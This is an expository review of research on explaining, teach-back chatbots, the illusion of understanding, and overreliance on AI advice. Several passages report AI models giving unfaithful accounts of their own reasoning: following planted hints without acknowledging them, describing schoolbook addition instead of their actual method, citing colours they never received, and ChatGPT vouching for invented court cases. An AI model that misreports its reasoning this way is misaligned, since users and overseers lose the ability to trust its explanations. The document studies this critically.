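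Tasks other than explaining may correct overconfidence just as well. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* reports experiments in which physics students watched an explainer video and some then had to apply its content to new situations. Immediately after this task, the illusion of understanding was 0.69 standard deviations smaller than after the video alone. The statistics appear to compare the same 89 students before and after the task, in which case some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. In a second experiment, easier tasks that only required students to remember the video worked about as well in the long term.

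### Adding someone who checks

Bisra and colleagues left out experiments that had people explain to someone else or that combined explaining with feedback, so their average of 0.55 is weak evidence about teach-back.

Doctors and nurses use teach-back to make sure patients have understood their instructions. After explaining a new medicine, a nurse might ask the patient to say in his own words how he will take it at home. If he forgets that he has to take it with food, she explains that part again, perhaps more simply, and asks him again. She repeats this until he gets everything right.

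This works for instructions because the nurse knows the right answer and can recognise a wrong one. The understanding involved is also limited, since the patient can correctly describe when to take the tablets without knowing how they work.

A chatbot can follow the same routine when it teaches people about a subject. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested this with 85 students and recent graduates in Europe. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four chatbots:

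- The standard chatbot gave a full answer straight away, as ChatGPT usually does.
- The explain-back chatbot gave a shorter answer and then asked people to explain what they had understood. If it found a mistake or a gap, it corrected them and asked again.
- The contrasting-answers chatbot added counterarguments or plausible wrong answers, followed by questions that people could choose to ignore.
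- The guided-hints chatbot held back the solution and led people towards it step by step.

Everyone used their chatbot for two tasks. They had six to eight minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about finding coins with a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded with a fixed marking scheme.

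On the concept task, people who used the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, but earned a grade of 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and earned a higher grade of 2.36. To compare ratings with grades, one can convert both to a scale from 0 to 100, with a rating of 1 becoming 0.

| Chatbot | Self-rating, 0–100 | Grade, 0–100 | Difference |
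|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91 | 63 | 28 |
| Explain-back | 83 | 79 | 4 |

The difference between self-ratings and grades shrinks by about 24 points. Only about 8 of those points come from lower self-ratings, and about 15 come from higher grades. If these averages are right, the people who explained back judged their understanding more accurately mainly because they understood more.

The conversion is crude, though, because a stricter marking scheme would have widened both gaps without changing what anyone knew. The averages also don't show how well each person judged themselves. If half the people in a group overrated themselves and half underrated themselves by the same amount, the average difference would be zero, although every member would be wrong. Eleftheriou and colleagues would need to compare each person's rating with that person's grade.

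It's also uncertain whether the self-ratings really differed. The paper's questionnaire results include tests labelled "Understanding", which appear to be the tests of self-ratings, but the figures for explain-back and guided hints are identical to those for grades. They are also positive, which for the grades means higher than the standard group, whereas the explain-back group rated itself lower. Someone seems to have entered the grade statistics twice. With about 21 people in each group, the difference between 4.65 and 4.32 could easily be chance, and we can't tell without a separate test.

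The evidence for higher grades is stronger but still not conclusive. The explain-back group outperformed the standard group by 0.74 standard deviations on the concept task and 0.70 on the puzzle. Both differences are fairly large, but neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .073 and .097). On the puzzle, guided hints did best, with a clearly significant advantage of 1.14 standard deviations. This makes sense, because someone stuck on a puzzle needs help with the next step more than a request to explain the previous one.

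The gains may not have come from explaining. The standard chatbot gave long answers, and some people complained of too many details. The other three chatbots kept their answers to a paragraph or two and, unlike the standard one, offered quizzes and summaries. The groups using them all had higher average grades than the standard group on both tasks. To isolate the effect of explaining back, the study needed another group that got the same short answers, quizzes and summaries but didn't have to explain.

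Users of the explain-back chatbot also gave only about one explanation per task. Two participants said it wasn't clear that they were supposed to respond to its request for an explanation. Another scrolled up to look at the chatbot's answer while explaining it. This may have helped them learn, but it makes the explanation a weaker check on what they could have said unaided.

According to the abstract, explaining back increased workload, but overall workload didn't differ reliably between the four chatbots in the main test (p = .647). On the concept task, people who sent the explain-back chatbot more messages tended to be more frustrated, but this may be because confused people wrote more. Trust and user experience ratings didn't differ reliably between the groups.

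According to the paper's text, people who explained back finished the concept task faster than those with the standard chatbot. But in the table, the difference in time has the same positive sign as the increases in grades and messages, which suggests that they took longer. That would be less surprising, since they had an extra step.

### Explaining code before using it

People can often ignore a request to explain in a chat about an academic concept, but a programming tool can make explaining compulsory. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested such a tool with 78 novice programmers, who had up to 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI. Another third could freely use code from the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rest had the same model, but the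 tool blocked its code until they had explained it.

When these users tried to add a block of code, a window prompted them to explain its causal logic and how it handled "state updates", or changes to the information the app keeps track of. A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5. It gave a 1 to someone who only said that clicking a button adds a course. Users needed at least a 3 to pass, which they could get by explaining, for example, that the app waits for the database to confirm the enrolment before it updates the list, so that the screen matches the database. If they failed, GPT-4o asked them two or three guiding questions without giving away the answer, and they tried again.

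Then Sankaranarayanan took the AI away from everyone and put a fault into their apps. The app no longer waited for the database, so a course could appear and then vanish when the user reloaded the page. People had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| Group (26 people each) | Average score of the app | Average time spent building | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 people (69%) |
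| AI without restrictions | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 people (23%) |
| AI, with compulsory explanations | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 people (62%) |

People who had to explain the code built apps nearly as good as those of people with unrestricted AI, and far more of them could repair the fault. The difference in repairs is unlikely to be due to chance. The ability to repair code is also a more useful outcome to measure than a self-rating or a grade, because programmers have to fix code that an AI wrote.

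But the compulsory question and the fault both involved state updates. Of the people in this group who repaired the fault, 64% said the explanation step was the only reason they knew where to look. They may have learned how the app works, or they may have remembered which part they were repeatedly asked about. A second fault, in a part of the app the question didn't cover, would have shown how far their understanding went. Sankaranarayanan also acknowledges that the interruption itself might have helped, since it slowed people down and made them look at the code.

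Checking the explanations was probably important too. People needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass, and 62% of the rejected explanations only repeated the request or the names in the code. Most people corrected this after one round of guiding questions, whereas nobody asked Elsayed and Verheyen's students to try again. Because everyone who explained also received feedback, the experiment can't separate the benefit of explaining from that of GPT-4o's questions.

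Among people with unrestricted AI, the six who repaired the fault had voluntarily asked Claude for explanations an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 times for the 20 who failed. The six may have learned from its answers, or they may have been more curious or more experienced to begin with. Either way, a fair test of compulsory explanations would include a group that has to read good explanations of the code.

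The experiment didn't ask people to rate their understanding, so we don't know whether those with unrestricted AI were overconfident. They may have known that they didn't understand their apps and not minded until something broke.

Some university courses now require students to explain code as part of an exam. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questions each student for 16 minutes about the program they submitted. Students' scores matched how well they were doing in their degree but were unrelated to the quality of their code, so a good program is weak evidence that a student can explain it. The study shows that an AI can assess such explanations, but it doesn't test whether students learn from giving them. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) recommends making students answer comprehension questions before they paste in AI-written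 code, which is close to what Sankaranarayanan tested.

### Learning the answer and learning the model

A programmer who can explain why her app waits for the database understands the app, but she hasn't learned how Claude came to write it that way or when Claude would leave out the wait. She may notice the next time Claude leaves it out, because she knows what the code should do. But that helps her only with problems she already understands. To predict where Claude is likely to go wrong on a new kind of problem, she would need to know something about Claude itself.

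Teach-back about the loan model would be feasible because there are so few possible kinds of borrower that a computer could work out the score for each one and check the lender's explanation against the full list. If she made a false claim about dependents, the website could show her two borrowers who differ only in their dependents and whose scores disprove the claim. She could then revise that part of her explanation, much as the student reading about the lungs revised his picture of the circulation.

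Nobody can make such a list for a chatbot, because it can receive endlessly many questions. A checker could test a user's claim on a sample of questions, but the claim might hold for all of them and fail on the next. Asking the chatbot whether the user has explained it correctly would be easier but much less reliable, because it may not describe accurately how it works.

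## When a user's explanation is fluent but wrong

Users who explain a chatbot's reasoning can usually check their explanation only against the reasons the chatbot gives, which may not match what produced its output. By contrast, a teacher can compare a student's explanation of the heart with a textbook, and anyone who doubts an explanation of a zipper can take the zipper apart. Explaining can also mislead people on its own, because people who explain why an answer is right tend to become more confident that it is.

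### Why a model's account of itself may be wrong

When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and generates the explanation one token at a time, just as it generated the answer. A true account of how it produced the answer would have to draw on facts such as the model's weights or its internal activity at the time. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model can't report these facts because it has no access to them while it writes. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change both texts, but it doesn't give the model this access. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

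Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyers treated this reply as a check, though it was only more output from the same model.

The argument is a good reason not to assume that a model's stated reasons are faithful, but it doesn't prove that they never are. The same network produces the answer and the explanation, so whatever influenced one may also influence the other, though we would have to measure how often this happens.

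An AI system can explain an answer by citing information it never received. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave greyscale pictures to systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers. Asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it had received no colours. The 160 participants saw the pictures in colour and didn't know that the systems had received greyscale versions. Those who saw explanations generally rated the systems as more competent than those who saw only answers, whether or not the systems had received colours. Current chatbots are far more capable than these systems, so the example mainly shows that people don't necessarily notice when a stated reason can't be the real one.

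*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to grade models' descriptions of their own decisions. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what blood pressure would have changed the prediction. If the prediction changes once the pressure falls to 110, an answer of 80 is correct but tells the doctor little, and an answer of 130 is wrong.

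The researchers built three sets of cases about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each set contained every possible combination of two to four facts, fewer than 2,000 cases in all. They had seven models make a prediction for every case, which showed exactly where each model's decisions changed. They then asked each model which changes to a case would have reversed its decision.

The models usually gave changes that worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models' answers tended to be too small. For the income predictions, the share of changes that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and data, only 15% of answers gave the smallest change exactly.

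Inconsistent decisions don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers asked one model the income question in 50 wordings, 91% of the changes that had failed to reverse its decision failed under every wording. In a blog post about the paper, Mayne suggests that the models didn't try to work out how they would respond to the changed case, and says that telling them to do so barely helped. Newer models may do better, although the more capable of these seven explained their own decisions no more accurately than the others.

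### How often stated reasons are faithful

Many models now write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Users may trust these steps more than an explanation written afterwards, because the steps come first and often improve the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the steps can still be unfaithful. By the paper's standard, faithful steps must include all the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but they don't have to cover every calculation.

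Researchers often add a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the rate varied by 50 percentage points among 12 models that anyone can download. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 35.5% and 53.9% for the two types that appeal to an expert's opinion or an earlier answer, and 69.9% for hints in metadata.

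Barez and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Newer models also follow planted hints less often, which leaves less to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may give different answers and different reasons when asked the same question twice, so one run is weak evidence for or against faithfulness.

It can be hard to tell which of a model's written reasoning steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first doubt had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, because the model had found a wrong sign in the position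 of a point. AI judges were poor at picking out the important steps, especially when the answer was correct. Du and colleagues didn't test people, but a user who explained the answer by citing the first doubt would sound as convincing as one who cited the second.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of stated reasons. The researchers argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained why. Five other AI models then predicted its decision about a similar case, such as a patient who differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it.

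The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations corrected 11% to 37% of the observers' errors, depending on the model. For example, if observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations would have corrected 9 of every 30 errors, or 30%.

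Most of this help came from information that any good explanation of the answer would contain, rather than from the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the observers did almost as well. For the Claude models, the improvement was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. The difference was reliable and fell between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families of models. Models therefore do seem to have some knowledge of their own decisions, contrary to the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument.

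Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction.

People may not be able to tell an account of how a model reached its answer from a text that only supports the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers by DeepSeek-R1 with an accompanying text, and asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes 56.5% of the time when the text was the reasoning R1 had written before answering, and 83% of the time when it consisted of arguments for the answer that a different model had written afterwards.

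### Passing a teach-back without understanding the model

A user could do everything right in a teach-back and still be wrong about the model, as one of the misleading explanations shows. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car in an emergency should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures.

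Suppose a user has to explain GPT-5.2's decision to an AI tutor. She writes that the model doesn't intervene when the same number of people would die either way. The tutor compares this with the model's explanation, finds nothing missing, and marks it correct. She now has good reason to rate her own understanding higher.

When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The user's general rule against intervening predicts that it would not swerve, so the rule can't explain both of the model's decisions. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

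The tutor checked the user's explanation against the model's text when it should have checked it against the model's behaviour. A more demanding tutor would make this worse by pushing her to reproduce a misleading explanation more exactly. The lending website would run the same risk if it had a chatbot describe the loan model and marked the lender's explanation against that description.

A stated reason can also be right about the subject but wrong about the model. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku internally adds 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. A user who repeats this has explained addition correctly but has not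 learned how the model adds.

### Predictions as an answer key

Forward simulation avoids this problem, because a checker can run the model on a new case without knowing its reasons. In the car example, one question about the swapped version would have exposed the user's mistake.

The new cases have to be ones where a right and a wrong explanation lead to different predictions. If the tutor had changed the colour of the car, the user would probably have predicted the decision correctly and kept her mistaken rule. Such cases are sometimes hard to find. Someone who believes that Claude adds by carrying digits will correctly predict 95 for 36 + 59, and will be right about nearly every other sum. Forward simulation can therefore show whether people know how a model behaves, but can't always show whether they know how it works inside. Behaviour matters more to the lender, who needs to know when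 the model is likely to be wrong.

Without such a test, people can easily mistake a helpful-sounding reason for knowledge of the model. In Hong and Roth's experiment, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions. After they saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice. But some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One participant saw that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

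*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested how predictions and self-ratings change as explanations get worse. Its 200 participants looked at wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A peak or valley in each curve decided its class, and a coloured highlight showed where to look. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlight partly off the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

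| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who agreed that they understood the AI | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% | 14 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% correct predictions. People shown accurate highlights did 19 points better than that, but those shown the worst highlights did only 2.5 points better, a loss of nearly all the ability to predict the AI. The share who felt they understood the AI fell by only about a third. Predictions fell faster only when measured against guessing. In percentage points, the share who felt they understood the AI fell further (22 points against 16.5). Still, more than a third of the people shown the worst highlights said they understood an AI whose decisions they could barely predict.

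Self-ratings were also least informative when people most needed them. Among people shown accurate highlights, those who felt they understood the AI tended to predict it somewhat better. In the other groups, self-ratings were mostly unrelated to how well people predicted the AI.

The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on written explanations alone. With accurate highlights, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. When asked what the AI looked for, only 12 of them named the rule, while nine described something else and two said they had found no pattern. The other 11 may have learned where to look without working out why it helped, or they may have struggled to put a shape into words. In another group, whose highlights were 85% accurate, 17 people named the rule, but nine of them predicted fewer than 16 decisions.

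An explanation prompt could therefore ask the user to write down how she thinks the model works, predict a few cases that her explanation should cover, and then see the results next to what she wrote. Chromik and colleagues' lenders did something similar, but they all answered the same test questions, whatever rules they had written down. Questions that target each person's own rule would show more clearly which part of the explanation was wrong.

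### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can go wrong even when an explanation is faithful, because they use it to answer questions it doesn't address. *Explanation Navigator* reports interviews with nine people about Alex, whose application for a higher credit card limit had received a score of 31. Participants saw three displays, one after another: a feature attribution, the smallest changes that would have led to a better score, and how the score would move if a single fact changed.

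Each display gave participants enough information to answer only some of the researchers' questions, but they rarely said that they couldn't tell. Instead, they based their answers on assumptions about how the display worked. One participant saw that three facts had lowered Alex's score and concluded that Alex's values were too low. But a fact can also lower a score because its value is too high, and the display didn't show which was the case. Seven of the nine assumed that the facts in the smallest set of changes had been the most important ones for the original score, which doesn't follow either.

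Seeing all three displays together didn't reliably correct these mistakes, even though the right answers were now on the screen. People tended to stick with the display they liked best and treat the others as confirming it.

The researchers then tested 316 people online with questions that included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". One group had only studied a display. A second had practised with a chatbot that told them when a question went beyond the display and explained why. A third group's chatbot also showed them another display with the answer. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test. The group that had only studied a display chose "cannot tell" for few of the questions that the display couldn't answer.

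| Practice before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, display of contributions | Unanswerable questions recognised, display of changes to one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Display only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also showed a suitable display | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Choosing "cannot tell" more often after hearing a chatbot point out limits can't fully explain people's improvement, because they also did better on questions that the display did answer. For the display of contributions, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full chatbot.

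An explanation prompt could encourage the same kind of guesswork. If the website asks the lender to explain how the loan model treats dependents, she may assume that the coloured table contains the answer and invent a rule to fit it. She might be more careful if the website also asked her what the table doesn't show. The study didn't ask people to write explanations, so this is untested.

### How explaining can persuade

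Well before Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, psychologists knew that explaining can raise confidence. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Derek Koehler, 1991) reviewed evidence that people who explain why a hypothesis might be true, or just imagine that it is, tend to become more confident in it. Koehler argues that they have to assume for a while that the hypothesis is true, and this affects how they see the problem, interpret the evidence and look for more. For example, someone who explains why a team might win on Saturday thinks of its best players and recent victories, and these come to mind again when she estimates its chances.

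This is compatible with the finding that people rate their understanding lower after explaining a device, because the tasks differ. Nobody doubts that zippers work, so a person explaining one has no claim to defend and can get stuck partway through. Explaining why a claim is true takes only some reasons in its favour, which are usually easy to find. Both effects could occur in one user. The lender might admit that she doesn't know how the model arrived at its estimate and also become more certain that the estimate is right.

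Explaining can also lead people to rules that are too general. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments, one about artefacts and one about people, in which participants learned to sort examples into categories. Explaining encouraged them to look for broad patterns, which helps when a pattern covers every case. But when the pattern had exceptions, participants who were asked to explain learned the categories less well than those who weren't, because they kept looking for a general rule when they needed to remember the exceptions.

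The loan model is full of such exceptions, and some of Chromik and colleagues' participants made up rules that ignored them. If the website asked the lender to explain each new row, as Chi and colleagues' results with the heart might suggest, she could become more attached to a rule that is only partly true. The textbook passage described a single system in which every part had a purpose, whereas a hundred decision trees need not follow any simple rule. Here, too, it would help to show her cases that might contradict her rule after she explains it.

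As in the policy experiments, the wording of the prompt matters. Asking a user "Why is this answer right?" gives her a conclusion to defend, while asking "How does the model work?" does not.

Some prompts are ambiguous. If the lender is asked on the website why a borrower received a score of 65%, she could describe how the model used the borrower's details, or she could argue that this borrower really is a risk. The second answer is easier and sounds just as good. A question such as "What would the model have predicted if this borrower had no dependents?" is harder to answer that way.

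### Reasons for and against

A common remedy for one-sided explaining is to ask people for reasons on the other side as well. Koehler's review also covers experiments in which people explained how an alternative could be true. Doing so tended to counteract the extra confidence they gained from explaining only one side.

Palod and colleagues tested an AI version in which people read the arguments instead of writing them. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight very hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants could follow an argument about a problem but usually couldn't solve it themselves. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly, and participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. There were five groups of 25 people.

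| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

People who read only arguments in favour accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone. Those who read arguments on both sides accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

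Palod and colleagues call two-sided arguments the only condition that improved both figures, but summaries also improved both in their results, though by less. The advantage of two-sided arguments is also uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements and could easily be chance. People who saw R1's full reasoning made just as many correct judgements overall, accepting more right answers but rejecting fewer wrong ones. The two-sided version would be better for someone who loses more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, as the lender may when a borrower stops paying.

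The result may not hold for users who have to write both sides themselves. An AI model can produce a plausible objection to a physics answer, but a person who can't solve the problem may think of only a weak one and might then take its weakness as a sign that the answer is right. Writing both sides should work better when users know the subject. The lender, for instance, can probably think of reasons why a borrower might or might not repay.

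Sarkar proposes that when users ask a chatbot to explain an answer, it should first tell them that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against the answer. Without the warning, people could mistake these arguments about the answer for an account of the model. Similarly, writing about both sides of a loan may help the lender decide whether to lend, but she would still need to predict the model's scores to find out whether she understands the model.

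## Experiments on reliance: do people follow right advice and reject wrong advice?

A lender who learns how little she understands the loan model still has to decide which of its recommendations to follow. Researchers would need to test whether explaining the model helps her decide by asking users to write how or why an AI reached its decisions, then counting how often they follow its right and wrong advice. No published experiment seems to have done this. But researchers have tried other ways of making people doubt themselves or think harder about advice, and the results suggest where asking for explanations might fail.

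*Engaging with AI* (2025) is probably the closest study. It compared several additions to an AI's suggestions, including questions that prompted users to reflect on the AI's reasoning, and measured how often people followed right and wrong suggestions. The researchers think the questions made people more critical. But a user can be critical of a suggestion without being able to explain how the model reached it, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effect of asking people to explain the model's reasoning.

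### The steps between explaining and deciding

An explanation prompt can improve decisions only if several things happen in order:

1. The user tries to explain how the model works, and doesn't just describe how to use it.
2. She notices a gap in her explanation.
3. She doubts the model's advice in the cases where the gap matters, and stays about as confident in the rest.
4. She checks the advice she doubts.
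5. Her checks are good enough to tell right advice from wrong.

If the lender can't say how the model treats dependents, for example, she should question a surprisingly low score for a borrower with four children and find out whether it is right. Even if each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only about a third of the time.

Experiments in which people explained an AI model cover only the beginning of this sequence. Many of Elsayed and Verheyen's students described how to use ChatGPT without trying to explain how it works, and the students' plans to use it didn't change. About half of Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants lowered their ratings after writing, which suggests they had noticed something missing. The later steps may go wrong, because in experiments by Meyers and colleagues, people who failed to explain one thing also lost confidence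 in their understanding of others.

Most of the experiments on reliance start after people have received advice. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. The lender could fail at either. She might suspect that a score is wrong and follow it anyway, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, as Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

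### How doubt can make decisions worse

Suppose an AI gives the right advice on 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a user follows 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. She gets 76 decisions right, 72 by following right advice and 4 by rejecting wrong advice. The table shows how these numbers change if she becomes more doubtful.

| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
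|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 |
| Doubts all advice more | 56 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 64 |
| Doubts only wrong advice more | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

In the second row, she follows both kinds of advice 20 percentage points less often. Her overreliance falls, which would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But she makes 12 more mistakes, because she avoids 4 errors by rejecting bad advice and makes 16 new ones by rejecting good advice. That would be worthwhile only if avoiding one of those 4 errors mattered more than four times as much as following a piece of good advice, as it might for a lender who loses far more on a default than she earns on a good loan.

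More generally, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the user follows a share *r* of its right advice and *w* of its wrong advice, her share of correct decisions is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

When an AI is right 80% of the time, the share of its right advice that a user follows (*r*) counts four times as much as the share of its wrong advice that she follows (*w*). A prompt that lowers *w* by 20 percentage points therefore helps only if it lowers *r* by less than 5 points.

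In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), people sorted news into categories with an AI that played one of several roles. When it played devil's advocate, people followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, which resembles general doubt. This happened whether the AI was accurate or not. An AI that only recommended an answer had the opposite effect. A third role, called the analyser, reduced both kinds of mistake, but only when the AI performed poorly.

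Explanations written by the AI can instead make people follow its advice more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of right advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They corrected wrong advice about as often either way (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, correct decisions would rise from about 64 to 67 per 100, even though people had become no better at telling good advice from bad. The paper warns against taking its result as evidence that they had. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also led people to follow an AI's predictions more, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

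Even if an explanation prompt made the lender doubt only the cases she doesn't understand, it might not avoid these problems, because the model can still be right about cases she can't explain. Suppose 40 of the 100 cases involve large families, and she has realised that she can't explain how the model treats them. If the model is as accurate for large families as for everyone else, it is right about 32 of the 40. If she now follows its advice on these families 50 percentage points less often, whether it is right or wrong, and treats the other 60 cases as before, she makes 64 correct decisions. That is the same number as if she had spread her doubt over all 100.

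What she does with the cases she doubts therefore matters more than how precisely she picks them. By following the advice, she got about 30 of the 40 cases right. If she works them out for herself and is right 90% of the time, she gets 36, and her total rises from 76 to about 82. If she is right only 70% of the time, she gets 28, and her total falls to about 74. Her own checks have to be right more than 76% of the time to improve her decisions. Less accurate checks could work well only if the model makes most of its mistakes on large families.

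### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and planned pauses are meant to stop doctors from settling on a diagnosis too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it with 199 online workers.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with one that had few carbohydrates but a similar flavour. Each choice offered about ten options. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by giving the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. A quarter of the time it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

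Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs:

- In the on-demand design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In the update design, people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- In the wait design, people spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the picture.

Other participants either worked without AI or saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

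| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it | no suggestion | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: made a different mistake | no suggestion | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Overreliance on the AI for this choice clearly fell when people were forced to think. They also seem to have become better at correcting the AI. Among those who rejected a wrong suggestion, about half chose the right ingredient in the forcing designs, compared with about a quarter when the suggestion appeared immediately. But people with no AI did much better than either group on the same questions. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could have been chance.

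The last row shows why Buçinca and colleagues found no overall improvement. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the total by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. People in the forcing designs must therefore have done worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. They rejected more bad suggestions but lost most of the benefit by also rejecting good ones. The figures are rough because they come from adjusted averages, but they closely match what we would expect if people had become more doubtful of all the AI's advice.

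According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. However, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, either in people's ratings or in their performance. People found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but found the task about equally difficult. With forcing, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, though neither difference was significant. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong, and this correlation is better evidence for a trade-off.

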